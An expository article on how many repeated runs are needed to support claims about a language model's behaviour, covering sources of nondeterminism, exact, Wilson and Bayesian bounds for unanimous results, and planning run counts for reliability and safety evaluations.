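# How many runs it takes to verify a language model's behaviour: small samples, stopping rules and unanimous results

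## What a repeated run of a model measures

A large language model is a program that writes text in response to a prompt and, in many products, also runs commands or operates other software. Researchers evaluate these models by giving them prompts and recording, for example, whether they solve a coding problem or refuse a dangerous request. A model can respond differently each time it gets the same prompt, so a claim that it "does X" is an estimate of how often it does X. That estimate often comes from a small number of attempts, commonly three.

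A researcher might test whether a model notices mistakes in documents by changing one figure in a financial report, so that a column no longer adds up, and asking the model for a summary. She might make the same request three times, each in a new conversation, and find that the model flags the error every time.

A *probe* is a fixed prompt or scenario, with fixed settings, for testing whether a model shows a behaviour. Here the probe consists of the report with its planted error, the request for a summary, the model version and the settings. Each fresh execution of the probe is a *run*. A run is a success if the model shows the behaviour, even an undesirable one such as lying, and a failure if it doesn't. The *criterion* is the rule, written before the runs, for deciding which runs count as successes. The *underlying rate*, written p, is the probability that a fresh run is a success. The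 researcher can't observe p directly, so she has to infer what she can about it from her 3/3, a *unanimous result*.

The criterion has to settle difficult cases before they arise. Suppose that in the third run the model remarks only that some totals "may merit a second look". A researcher who already has two successes will be tempted to count it. The criterion also has to cover runs that crash. *ARIA* (2026) presents a framework in which a language model tests car infotainment systems, and reports six scenarios run five times each. The model flagged a known defect in all five repetitions, which is about as close to the planted-error example as published work gets. In the other scenarios, the runs differed mainly in whether they finished, because some ended in an error before reaching a verdict. Leaving such runs out is risky because they may not be a random subset. In *How Reproducible Are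 Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026), 70 of 627 planned outputs were missing, and not at random, since a model that fails on a prompt once is more likely to fail on it again.

The scoring can vary too. Many evaluations use a second language model as the judge, and *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, measured this variation by having the judge rescore the same transcripts three times. The success rates for two models had standard deviations of 0.95 and 0.79 percentage points, compared with 1.21 and 0.70 when the agents repeated their work from scratch. Both effects were small and neither changed the ranking, but the judge contributed about as much noise as the agents did.

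### Where the variation comes from

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and usually draws the next token at random from those probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on why AI agents behave differently from run to run, give the standard formula. If token i has score $z_i$, its probability is

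$$p_T(i) = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

where T is the *temperature*, a setting that the experimenter can often choose. Their toy example is a customer-support agent with four possible next tokens, which stand for looking up the order, escalating the case, asking a question and denying the request, with scores 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. At T = 1 the agent looks up the order with probability 0.637. At T = 0.5 that rises to 0.869, and at T = 2 it falls to 0.453, while the chance of a flat denial goes from about 0.1% at the low temperature to 7.9% at the high one. The scores are the same throughout. This is why a probe includes its settings: with a different temperature, the planted-error probe may have a different p.

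As T approaches zero, the highest-scoring token takes all the probability, and software that offers a temperature of 0 normally just picks that token. Runs at temperature 0 can still differ. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab (2025) asked a large open model, Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, 1,000 times at temperature 0 to tell them about the physicist Richard Feynman. They got 80 distinct completions, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. From the next token, 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". The other differences came later.

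Repeated runs can differ because computers store numbers to limited precision, which makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, whereas subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles requests from many customers in batches, and the batch size, which depends on how busy the server is, affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. A change in load therefore changes the tokens' scores very slightly, and when two tokens are nearly tied, this can change which one is chosen. He and Thinking Machines Lab argue that a popular older explanation, that parallel processor cores finish in an unpredictable order, plays no part in ordinary text generation. Their experiment supports this, since all 1,000 completions were identical after they substituted routines that add in the same order whatever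 the batch size.

Few experimenters can rely on that fix. In the lab's own test, which it describes as unoptimised, 1,000 short requests took 42 seconds with the improved deterministic routines and 26 without. *LLM-42* (2026) reports a larger slowdown in one realistic case, where a single request that needed determinism cut the throughput of a batch of eleven by 56%. The slowdown may be shrinking. The routines in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) add a few percent to the time spent on matrix multiplication. In that paper's tests, a standard library, cuBLAS, gave results that differed from the single-request result at eleven of twelve batch sizes on every chip.

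Eighty distinct texts can all show the same behaviour. If all 80 flagged a planted error in different words, p would be 1. According to *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026), the numerical noise significantly affects tokens with probabilities between about 0.2 and 0.8, where the model is undecided, but has a negligible effect on those with probabilities near 0 or 1.

Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, found no combination of settings that made every model they tested deterministic, but a small Llama 3 model on a local laptop always repeated its output once they fixed the random seed, the number that starts the random draws. With a set-up like that, three runs give no more information than one. Blackwell and colleagues also sent the same 100 questions to nominally the same model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through Microsoft's service and through OpenAI's. Over 90 repetitions,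 the average scores were 0.833 and 0.840, a small but statistically significant difference, so the provider should also count as one of a probe's settings.

Agents, meaning models that act through tools over many steps, add further sources of variation. Web pages change between runs, databases get new rows and requests time out, and as Hydari and Iqbal point out, fixing a random seed prevents none of this. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports the largest measurement of the combined effect. It used SWE-Bench-Verified, a set of 500 real software issues that an agent must fix and that automated tests then check. Three open models, two scaffolds (the software through which a model reads files and runs commands) and two temperature settings gave twelve configurations, each run ten times on the full benchmark, for a total of 60,000 attempts. Within a configuration,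 the score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on which of the ten runs was used. One model at temperature 0 scored from 19.8% to 25.2%. Each of these scores is an average over 500 tasks, which smooths out most of the variation in any single task.

Pairs of runs typically diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. For one agent, the median first difference came at token 5 at its usual temperature and at token 56 at temperature 0, so the lower temperature delayed the split but didn't prevent it. Bjarnason and colleagues describe one pair of runs at temperature 0 on a task from the Django web framework. The two runs matched for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search" and the other "Let me check". As a result, the first run's first command searched one specific file, while the second's searched a whole directory. The first run put its patch in the wrong place and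 failed, and the second fixed the bug.

The models in that study were modest by the standards of late 2026, but newer models also vary. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a coding benchmark that gives partial credit, Grok 4.6's scores on a single task had an average standard deviation of about 10 points over five runs.

### Why three runs became common

Researchers seem to choose three runs more for budget reasons than statistical ones. The 60,000 attempts above used 25.58 billion tokens, or roughly 426,000 each. Bjarnason and colleagues report that most papers on agents run each task only once, and *Code Benchmarks Should Prioritize Rigor, Reliability, and Reproducibility* (2025) reports that a significant fraction of code benchmarks lack repeated experiments. Three runs look thorough by comparison, though a few groups do far more. The data-science protocol in *One Run Is Not Enough* (2026) repeats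 each prompt about 100 times.

Blackwell and colleagues' statement that it is "rarely necessary to conduct more than three repeats" applies to the average score on a whole benchmark, not to a single probe. Their benchmarks had 100 or 5,760 questions, run at temperature 0 with a fixed seed, and their target was a prediction interval no wider than 0.01. Most of the precision comes from averaging over that many questions.

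In *Do Repetitions Matter?*, Alvarado Gonzalez, Bruno Hernandez and colleagues (2025) tested the three-run practice. They gave eight models 105 mathematics problems in English and Spanish, with and without an instruction to reason step by step, and ran every combination three times at temperature 0.7. In 10 of 12 slices of the data, a ranking based on one run put at least one pair of models in a different order from the ranking based on all three. The 12 slices are presumably the four combinations of language and prompt style, counted once per run. They conclude that single-run leaderboards are fragile and recommend at least two runs.

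The result is weaker than it sounds, because the three-run ranking that serves as the truth includes the single run under test. All three runs together match that ranking by construction, and nobody knows whether three more runs would have reproduced it. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* identifies the same fault in its own earlier rule for deciding how many runs suffice. That rule compared R runs with the mean of those same R runs, so it could never fail at R. Alvarado Gonzalez and colleagues also report that no verdict of statistical significance changed between one run and three, and that the standard error fell by only about 5%. Their data on individual problems are more relevant to a probe. The GPT-4 family changed its answer across the three runs on about 35% of problems, and Grok-4 on about 10%.

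### The model behind the arithmetic

To get from 3/3 to a statement about p, one needs an assumption about how runs relate to each other. The usual assumption is that the runs of a probe are independent and that each succeeds with the same probability p, like tosses of one possibly biased coin. The chance of k successes in n runs is then

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

and for three successes in three runs it is simply p³. Evaluators use this model routinely. *MathArena* (2025), a leaderboard for mathematics competitions, treats each of four answers per question as such a toss when it computes its error bars.

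For one probe, run a number of times fixed in advance, it is reasonable to start by assuming that the runs are independent and the rate is constant. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) make these assumptions for repeated runs of a coding problem in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*. They note two technical reasons the assumptions can fail: a provider that returns stored answers would break the independence, and a service that changes over time would break the constant rate. They did not set up their experiment to detect either problem. The more common failures come from what the experimenter does with the runs.

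One mistake is to count runs that share a prompt as if each had its own. Three runs on one doctored report are evidence of how the model handles that report, but only weak evidence of how it handles others, because whatever makes this error easy to spot is present in all three. Zhou and colleagues ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems. On average, a model passed all five runs or failed all five on about 80% of the problems, so another run on the same problem usually added little information. The intraclass correlation measures this as the share of total variation that comes from differences between prompts. *ReliableEval* (2025) found that even rewording a prompt without altering its meaning could affect the results of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

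The formula also doesn't apply if the researcher decides when to stop by looking at the results, because it assumes that n was fixed in advance. If she stops at three runs because all three succeeded, but would have continued after a failure until the success rate looked acceptable, then n depends on the outcomes.

Selecting which probes to report can also mislead readers. Suppose a researcher plants an error in each of forty reports and runs the model three times on each. If the model flags each error with probability one half, it will flag about five of the forty in all three runs, since 40 × 0.5³ = 5. If she presents one of those five without mentioning the other thirty-five, her reader sees a perfect record when the true rate is 50%.

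### Four claims that one result might support

"The model flags planted errors" can mean at least four things, and they need different evidence.

The claim that a model shows a behaviour can mean that the behaviour is possible, which a single success establishes if the criterion was sound. It can also mean that the behaviour occurs at a given rate, for instance in about 70% of runs, which is an estimate and needs a margin of error. Or it can mean that the behaviour occurs reliably enough for someone to depend on it in the next run and the hundred after that. This requires failures to be rare, and a short series of runs can easily miss rare failures.

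Results for coding agents show how much these claims can differ. One agent in the study by Bjarnason and colleagues solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time. One could not have predicted the last two figures from the average alone, because tasks evidently differ a great deal in their underlying success rates. If every task had a 34.4% chance of being solved, the agent would have solved about 88% at least once in five attempts and about 0.5% every time. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, Qwen 3.8 Max earned full credit at least once in five runs on 5 of 100 tasks, but in all five runs on none, so someone who saw only its best runs would overestimate what it can do reliably.

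The fourth claim is that the behaviour occurs more often than in a *baseline*, a comparison condition that uses the same probe without the change being tested. Here the baseline is the original report, in which every column adds up. Some models add a warning about the figures to any financial summary. If this one does, it may score 3/3 on the original report under the same criterion, in which case its 3/3 on the doctored report is no evidence that it detected the error. The researcher therefore needs runs of both versions to claim that the planted error changed the model's behaviour. Both rates are then uncertain, and if the baseline runs all give the same output, the baseline rate can look more certain than it is.

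## What three successes in three runs support

The researcher with the doctored report saw the model flag the error in all three runs, but three runs are too few to show that it always does. To see which underlying success rates are plausible, she can calculate p³, the chance of three successes in three runs, for different values of the rate p.

| Underlying rate | Chance of 3/3 |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8% |
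| 0.3 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 12.5% |
| 0.7 | 34.3% |
| 0.8 | 51.2% |
| 0.9 | 72.9% |
| 0.99 | 97.0% |

A model that flags the error half the time will still score 3/3 in one experiment out of eight, and a model that flags it 80% of the time will do so in about half of them. Three successes are better evidence against low rates, since a model that flags the error only 20% of the time would almost never score 3/3.

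### The exact bound

To turn the table into a bound, the researcher decides how improbable 3/3 has to be under a given rate before she rejects that rate. The usual threshold is 5%, so she solves

$$p^3 = 0.05, \qquad p = 0.05^{1/3} \approx 0.368$$

Any rate below 0.368 would produce 3/3 less than 5% of the time, so she rejects those rates and keeps everything from 0.368 to 1. Her 95% *lower confidence bound* is therefore 0.368. A lower confidence bound is the smallest underlying rate that the data don't rule out at a stated confidence level. Hers is one-sided because she guards only against setting it too high.

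Published results more often give a two-sided interval, which has a lower and an upper limit and allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. The lower limit is then 0.025^(1/3), or about 0.292. The upper limit is 1, because a model that always succeeds would certainly score 3/3. Statisticians call this the Clopper-Pearson interval, after the two who introduced it in 1934, or the exact interval, because it uses the binomial formula rather than an approximation. Thulin (2013) notes in *The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* that the limits normally require software, but that a unanimous result has a simple formula. For n successes in n runs at confidence level 1 − α, the lower limit is (α/2)^(1/n), or α^(1/n) for the one-sided bound.

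The figures 0.368 and 0.292 therefore come from the same data, and both are labelled "95%". The one-sided bound, 0.368, suits a claim that the model does something at least a given fraction of the time, provided the researcher chose to use a one-sided bound before the runs.

She can also choose a different level of confidence. The one-sided bound is 0.585 at 80%, 0.464 at 90% and 0.215 at 99%. Or she can start from the claim that the model flags the error more than a proportion p of the time, and calculate the confidence that 3/3 gives it, which is 1 − p³. This is 87.5% for the claim that the model flags the error more than half the time, and 27% for the claim that it does so more than 90% of the time. So 3/3 doesn't even establish, at the conventional 95% level, that the model flags the error more than half the time.

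The same arithmetic applies in reverse when a behaviour never appears. After 0/3, the researcher can rule out rates above 0.632 with one-sided 95% confidence, but she could still have missed a behaviour that occurs in 60% of runs.

### What "95% confidence" means

The 95% refers to how often the method gives a correct bound over many experiments, not to the probability that p is above 0.368.

With three runs, the exact one-sided method can give only four lower bounds: 0 after no successes, 0.017 after one, 0.135 after two and 0.368 after three. If the true rate is 0.3, the first three bounds are correct, because they lie below 0.3, and the fourth is wrong. A model with this rate scores 3/3 in 2.7% of experiments, so the method errs that often. If the true rate is 0.5, the method can't err, because all four bounds are below 0.5. Whatever the true rate is, the method errs at most 5% of the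 time.

This guarantee applies across all of a researcher's experiments, including the many that end in 1/3 and give an uninteresting bound, but not to the 3/3 results taken alone. If the true rate is 0.3, every 3/3 result gives a wrong bound.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, also distinguish a confidence interval from a *credible interval*, which does have a 95% probability of containing the true rate. To calculate one, the researcher has to say how plausible she found each rate before the runs.

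### Other intervals from the same three runs

The most familiar interval is the normal approximation found in introductory textbooks. If p̂ is the observed success rate, the 95% interval is

$$\hat{p} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}$$

The usual 95% confidence interval for a success rate relies on the central limit theorem, the "CLT" in the title of Bowyer and colleagues' paper. The theorem says that the average of a large number of independent observations roughly follows a bell curve. For 3/3, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100%. For 2/3, it runs from 13% to 120%. The bootstrap, a popular alternative, redraws samples at random from the observed data to see how much the average varies. It also fails on a unanimous result, because every sample redrawn from three successes is three successes, and the interval again has no width.

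Bowyer and colleagues found the same failures in real evaluations. On a tool-use benchmark with 20 questions and a mathematics competition with 15, some of the normal-approximation error bars had zero width and others extended below 0% or above 100%.

The Wilson interval, from 1927, also uses the bell curve but avoids this problem. For each candidate rate p, it calculates the spread that results would have if p were true, and keeps p if the observed rate lies within 1.96 standard errors of it. When every run succeeds, the condition is

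$$1-p \le 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

which simplifies to p ≥ n/(n + 1.96²). For three runs, this is 3/6.84, or about 0.439.

The Bayesian approach starts from a *prior*, a distribution describing how plausible each rate seemed before the runs. The simplest choice is the uniform prior, under which all rates between 0 and 1 are equally plausible. The researcher then weights each rate by the probability of three successes at that rate, p³, and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. The resulting *posterior* distribution has density 4p³, so the probability that the rate is below x is x⁴. The middle 95% of this distribution runs from 0.398 to 0.994.

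From the posterior, she can calculate how likely it is that the model's success rate exceeds a given value, which is the kind of statement people often want from a confidence interval. The probability that the model flags the error more than half the time is 1 − 0.5⁴, or 94%, and the probability that it does so more than 90% of the time is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%. The mean of the posterior is 0.8, which is also the probability that the next run succeeds. This follows Laplace's *rule of succession*, which puts the chance of another success after s successes in n trials at (s + 1)/(n + 2). Under the same prior, the chance that the next m runs all succeed is 4/(4 + m), which is 57% for three more runs and 29% for ten.

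The Bayesian interval's upper limit of 0.994 excludes a model that always flags the error, even though three successes are no evidence against such a model. The limit is below 1 because the method cuts 2.5% from each end of the posterior whatever the data. For a unanimous result it makes more sense to cut the whole 5% from the lower end, which gives a 95% probability that the rate is above 0.473.

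### Why Wilson's lower limit is optimistic

A 95% interval with equal error at both ends should exclude a low rate only if that rate would produce a result at least as high as the observed one less than 2.5% of the time. Wilson's lower limit for 3/3, 0.439, doesn't meet this standard. A rate just below it would produce three successes in three runs 8.4% of the time, over three times the 2.5% allowed. The error arises because Wilson's method uses a bell curve, which is symmetric and continuous, to approximate a count that can only be 0, 1, 2 or 3.

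The one-sided Wilson bound is worse. At 95% confidence, the lower bound for 3/3 is 0.526, so the researcher could claim that the model flags the error more often than not. But a model that flags it exactly half the time would produce 3/3 in 12.5% of experiments, so her risk of wrongly making that claim could be 12.5% instead of the nominal 5%. Thulin leaves this bound out of his comparison because of its "very poor performance".

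Statisticians nonetheless widely recommend the two-sided Wilson interval, because they judge intervals by *coverage*, the proportion of repeated experiments in which the interval contains the true rate, and often average it over many possible rates. For three runs, one can calculate this average directly by treating all rates as equally likely and adding up how often each of the four possible results occurs with the true rate inside its interval.

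| Method | 95% interval for 3/3 | Chance of 3/3 at a rate just below the lower limit | Average coverage with three runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 1 to 1 | nearly 100% | 50% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 0.292 to 1 | 2.5% | 99.5% |
| Wilson | 0.439 to 1 | 8.4% | 95.6% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 0.398 to 0.994 | 6.3% | 95.0% |

The Wilson interval looks excellent by this measure. It misses rates just below 0.439 too often but never misses rates between 0.44 and 0.56, because all four possible intervals include that range. The exact interval is much more cautious than its stated level, and its coverage with three runs never falls below 97.5%. The normal approximation's interval contains the true rate about half the time.

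### The case for Wilson and the case for the exact bound

Bowyer and colleagues compared the methods by simulation, so they knew the true success rate in each case. They drew 100 success rates at random between 0 and 1 and, for each rate, generated 200 sets of results at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100), for a total of 80,000 simulated evaluations. For each evaluation they computed intervals at 100 confidence levels between 80% and 99.5%, then counted how often the intervals contained the true rate. They repeated this five times with different random seeds, which barely changed the results. Each data point represents a different question in a benchmark, but the mathematics is the same for repeated runs of one probe if the runs are independent.

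At small sample sizes, intervals from the normal approximation and the bootstrap contained the true rate much less often than their stated confidence implies. Even with 100 data points, the 95% normal intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals stayed close to their stated confidence at every sample size, and Bowyer and colleagues recommend either. They consider the exact interval too wide in practice.

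The main simulation suits the Bayesian interval because it draws the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval assumes as its prior, which guarantees average coverage of 95%. Bowyer and colleagues also drew the true rates from distributions concentrated near 0.17, 0.5 or 0.83. In those tests the Bayesian intervals tended to be too wide, though this improved quickly with more data.

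An average can also hide poor coverage at the rates that matter most to the experimenter. Suppose a model flags the error 95% of the time. It will score 2/3 in about one three-run experiment in seven, and the Wilson interval will then stop at 0.939 and the Bayesian one at 0.932, both below the true rate. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals therefore contain the true rate only 86% of the time, compared with 99% for the exact interval. When the score is 2/3, both make the model look less reliable than it is, which is the opposite of the error in Wilson's limit for 3/3.

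This disagreement long predates language models. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) showed that the coverage of the normal approximation can be erratic even in large samples. With a true rate of 0.005, its coverage rises to 94.5% at 591 trials, then drops to 79.2% at 592. For samples of 40 or fewer, they recommend either the Wilson interval or the Jeffreys interval, a Bayesian interval whose prior gives extra weight to rates near 0 and 1. They call the Clopper-Pearson interval "wastefully conservative" and advise against it unless coverage must never fall below the stated level.

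Brown and colleagues' own work, however, gives some support to the exact bound for unanimous results. They found that the coverage of the Jeffreys interval drops sharply for rates very near 0 and 1, and attributed this to limits that are too tight when every trial has the same outcome. They therefore offered a modified version that, for unanimous results, replaces the Jeffreys limit with the Clopper-Pearson limit, (α/2)^(1/n). This lowers the limit from 0.708 to 0.590 for seven successes in seven trials, and from 0.464 to 0.292 for three in three.

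Several statisticians who commented on the paper thought that a 95% interval should contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. George Casella wrote that "when you say 95% you should mean 95%!" Chris Corcoran and Cyrus Mehta objected to treating excess coverage as just as bad as a shortfall, and argued that most people would rather have an interval that contains the true rate more often than stated. All three favoured other intervals with the same guarantee that are usually shorter than Clopper-Pearson's. Thulin prefers Clopper-Pearson, partly because the shortest of these alternatives can behave oddly. For example, its 90% interval doesn't always lie inside its 95% interval.

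The choice depends on what the interval is for. A researcher who puts error bars on 200 probes can reasonably care about average coverage, since intervals that are slightly too short for some probes will be balanced by others that are too long. Someone who makes a claim about a single probe can't rely on that balance, and usually has no reason to think the probe's rate came from a uniform distribution. Thulin points out that coverage tends to be poor near 0 and 1, and that people who don't study such rates may not mind. But evaluators do study such rates when they want to show that a model reliably does something, or almost never does.

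The exact one-sided bound of 0.368 is therefore the safer figure to quote for a single claim that rests on 3/3. It holds whatever the true success rate is, and anyone can check it by cubing 0.368. It assumes that the researcher fixed the number of runs in advance. If she could keep checking the results and stop whenever she liked, the bound would have to be lower.

This caution makes only a modest difference. Thulin shows that for mixed results, the lower limit of the exact interval is the one that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would calculate after discarding one success. The same algebra works for 3/3, whose exact lower limit of 0.292 is the Bayesian limit for 2/2. In large samples, the exact interval is wider than the Wilson interval by about 1/n on average, or one percentage point at 100 runs.

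### What 3/3 is good evidence for

A 3/3 result is still useful despite its low bound. If the criterion is sound, the first success shows that the behaviour is possible. The second and third help guard against random scoring mistakes. If a judge wrongly marks 10% of failures as successes, a model that never flags the error would score a success in one run out of ten, but 3/3 in only one out of a thousand three-run experiments. This protection disappears if the judge makes the same mistake every time.

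A *likelihood ratio* measures how strongly a result favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the result under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. For three successes in three runs, it equals the cube of the ratio between the two success rates. That result is 64 times as probable at a rate of 0.8 as at a rate of 0.2, since (0.8/0.2)³ = 64. Three runs can therefore nearly be enough to tell whether the model usually flags the error or rarely does.

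Three successes in three runs are much less useful for comparing higher success rates. They favour a rate of 0.9 over 0.5 by (0.9/0.5)³, or about 5.8 to 1, and 0.9 over 0.8 by only 1.4 to 1. The best-supported rate is 1, which makes three successes certain, but even that is favoured over 0.5 by only 8 to 1. So three successes can't provide strong evidence against a rate of 0.5, whatever the alternative.

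### How a prior changes the reading

A likelihood ratio measures how far the researcher should change her mind, but her conclusion also depends on what she believed before the runs. She multiplies her prior odds for a hypothesis by the likelihood ratio to get her new odds. Suppose she considers only two possibilities, a reliable model with a success rate of 0.9 and an unreliable one with a rate of 0.5. If she thought them equally likely beforehand, 3/3 raises the probability of the reliable one to 85%. If she had given it only a 10% chance, perhaps because similar models had done badly, the same result raises it to 39%, so the unreliable one is still more likely.

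The same applies when any rate is possible. The uniform prior is equivalent to adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the data, which is where the rule of succession gets its extra 1 and 2. A sceptic might instead add one success and nine failures. After three successes in three runs, she estimates the chance that the next run succeeds at 4/13, or 31%, and gives only a 7% probability to a rate above one half. An optimist who adds nine successes and one failure gets 12/13, or 92%. Their estimates depend largely on the ten imaginary results, which outnumber the three real ones.

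Laplace knew this. He used his rule to calculate the odds that the sun will rise tomorrow, given 5,000 years of sunrises, and got about 1.8 million to 1. He added that the odds are far greater for someone who understands what makes the sun rise.

In the five-run experiment by Zhou and colleagues, results were unanimous on about 80% of problems, which suggests that language models have success rates near 0 or 1 more often than the uniform prior assumes. As a rough illustration, suppose a model always succeeds on 40% of probes, never succeeds on another 40%, and has success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 on the remaining 20%. A randomly chosen probe then scores 3/3 with probability 0.4 + 0.2 × ¼ = 0.45. After that result, the next run of the same probe succeeds with probability (0.4 + 0.2 × ⅕)/0.45, or about 98%, compared with 80% under the uniform prior.

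This reading of the same three runs is far more favourable, but it depends on assumptions that five runs per problem can't verify. A problem with a success rate of 0.95 passes all five runs 77% of the time, so it usually looks like a problem the model never fails. If the first group of probes really had a rate of 0.95, the chance of success on the next run would fall to 93%. The prior also came from programming problems, so a researcher who studies planted errors in financial reports would need evidence that her probes behave similarly.

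## How many runs each kind of claim needs

The bound of 0.368 for 3/3 comes from fixing the number of runs and solving for the rate. To plan an experiment, the researcher chooses the rate she wants to claim and solves for the number of runs. If all n runs succeed, her one-sided 95% lower bound is 0.05^(1/n), which exceeds a target rate p₀ when

$$n > \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln p_0}$$

For a target of 0.9 the right-hand side is 28.4, so she needs 29 successes in 29 runs.

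That plan allows no failures, so she may prefer to allow one or two from the start. She then needs enough runs that a model with a rate of exactly p₀ would stay within that limit at most 5% of the time. For a target of 0.9 and at most one failure, 46 runs are enough, because 0.9⁴⁶ + 46 × 0.1 × 0.9⁴⁵ = 0.048. With 45 runs the probability is 0.052, which is slightly too high.

| Claim: the underlying rate is above | Runs with no failures | Runs with at most one failure | Runs with at most two failures |
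|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 8 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 0.9 | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 0.95 | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 0.99 | 299 | 473 | 628 |

When the target success rate is high, the number of runs needed with no failures is roughly 3 divided by the acceptable failure rate, so raising the target from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles it. Allowing one failure requires nearly 60% more runs, and allowing two requires slightly more than twice as many. The tester has to choose how many failures to allow before the first run.

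A claim needs fewer runs at a lower confidence level. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) uses 90% confidence, at which 45 cases without a violation are enough to put the violation rate below 5%, compared with 59 at 95% confidence. A few failures in a long series still leave a useful, though weaker, claim. With 100 cases, the paper's upper bound on the violation rate is 2.3% after no violations, 3.8% after one, 9.1% after five and 15% after ten.

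### The chance that a good model passes

A model with a true rate of 0.9 succeeds in all 29 runs only 4.7% of the time, since 0.9²⁹ = 0.047. The test is designed to reject models whose rate is 0.9 or lower, so a researcher who expects a rate of about 0.9 would be wasting her money on it. Besides the confidence level, she should check the *power* of her plan, which is the probability that the experiment will support the claim if the model has the rate she expects.

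| True rate | 29/29 | At least 45/46 | At least 59/61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 4.7% | 4.8% | 4.9% |
| 0.95 | 23% | 32% | 41% |
| 0.98 | 56% | 77% | 88% |
| 0.99 | 75% | 92% | 98% |

All three plans test whether the rate is above 0.9 and carry nearly the same risk of a false claim, but a good model is much less likely to fail the longer ones. A model needs a true rate of about 0.992 to have an 80% chance of passing the 29/29 test.

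Alternatively, if the researcher expects a rate of 0.9, she can aim to show only that the model flags the error more than half the time. If the true rate is 0.9, a plan that requires five successes in five runs has 59% power, and one that requires at least seven in eight has 81%. Showing that the rate is above 0.8 would take about 83 runs for 80% power, by the usual normal approximation.

Scoring errors also reduce power, and at high targets they can determine the result. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of successes as failures, a flawless model will score 299/299 only 5% of the time. A plan to test whether a success rate is above 0.99 therefore needs either a nearly perfect judge or a rule, written in advance, for rechecking apparent failures.

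These counts apply to claims about one rate, and comparisons usually need more runs. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that 299 prompts without a harmful response are enough to support the claim that a model's harm rate is below 1%. Kaur also calculates that about 3,679 prompts per model are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5% between two models.

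### When the behaviour never appears

Evaluators often hope to see no successes, for example when the behaviour is lying or helping with a crime. After 0 successes in n runs, the exact one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate p is 1 − 0.05^(1/n). For larger n, the *rule of three* approximates this bound as 3/n. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) ≈ −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is close to 3/n. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out the rule for medical researchers in 1983.

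| Runs, all without the behaviour | Rule of three | Exact upper bound | Chance of missing a behaviour with a rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 63% | 97% |
| 10 | 30% | 26% | 90% |
| 30 | 10% | 9.5% | 74% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% | 37% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% | 4.9% |

The rule of three is useless for three runs because its upper bound is 100%, so the exact bound of 63% is the one to quote.

The last column shows the chance that a behaviour with rate r never appears in n runs, which is (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 1%, the experimenter needs 69 runs for an even chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, 230 for a 90% chance and 299 for a 95% chance. The planning table also includes 299, because showing that a model succeeds more than 99% of the time is the same calculation as showing that it fails less than 1% of the time. For r = 0.1%, a 95% chance requires 2,995 runs. *Two Conformal Constructions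 for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gives the same figure for the number of human-written documents that a detector of AI-written text must process without a false alarm to show that its false-alarm rate is below 0.1%.

Medical researchers use the same arithmetic to plan trials. *Angiopoietin-like 3-derivative LNA043 for cartilage regeneration in osteoarthritis* reports a first trial in humans with three treated patients per group. The trial's statisticians noted that an adverse event would need a rate of at least 42% to have an 80% chance of appearing in at least one of the three.

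Zero occurrences also mean little if the criterion tends to miss the behaviour. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises them to check how thoroughly researchers looked for harm in a trial before interpreting a count of zero. If a judge recognises only half of a model's lies, a lying rate of 1% looks like 0.5%, and the number of runs needed rises from 299 to 598.

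It helps to set the tolerable error rate beforehand. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, set a tolerance of 20% for false detections. The evaluator made none in 20 components, which puts the upper limit on its rate at 13.9%, so it passed. The paper presents this as a limit on the error rate under the sampled conditions, not as proof that the evaluator makes no false detections.

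Kaur applies the calculation to public safety benchmarks, treating each prompt as an independent trial. AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful requests, would miss a harm rate of 0.1% about 59% of the time. The largest of the eight benchmarks Kaur examines, with 2,100 prompts, would miss it 12% of the time. Both are large enough to detect a harm rate of 1%.

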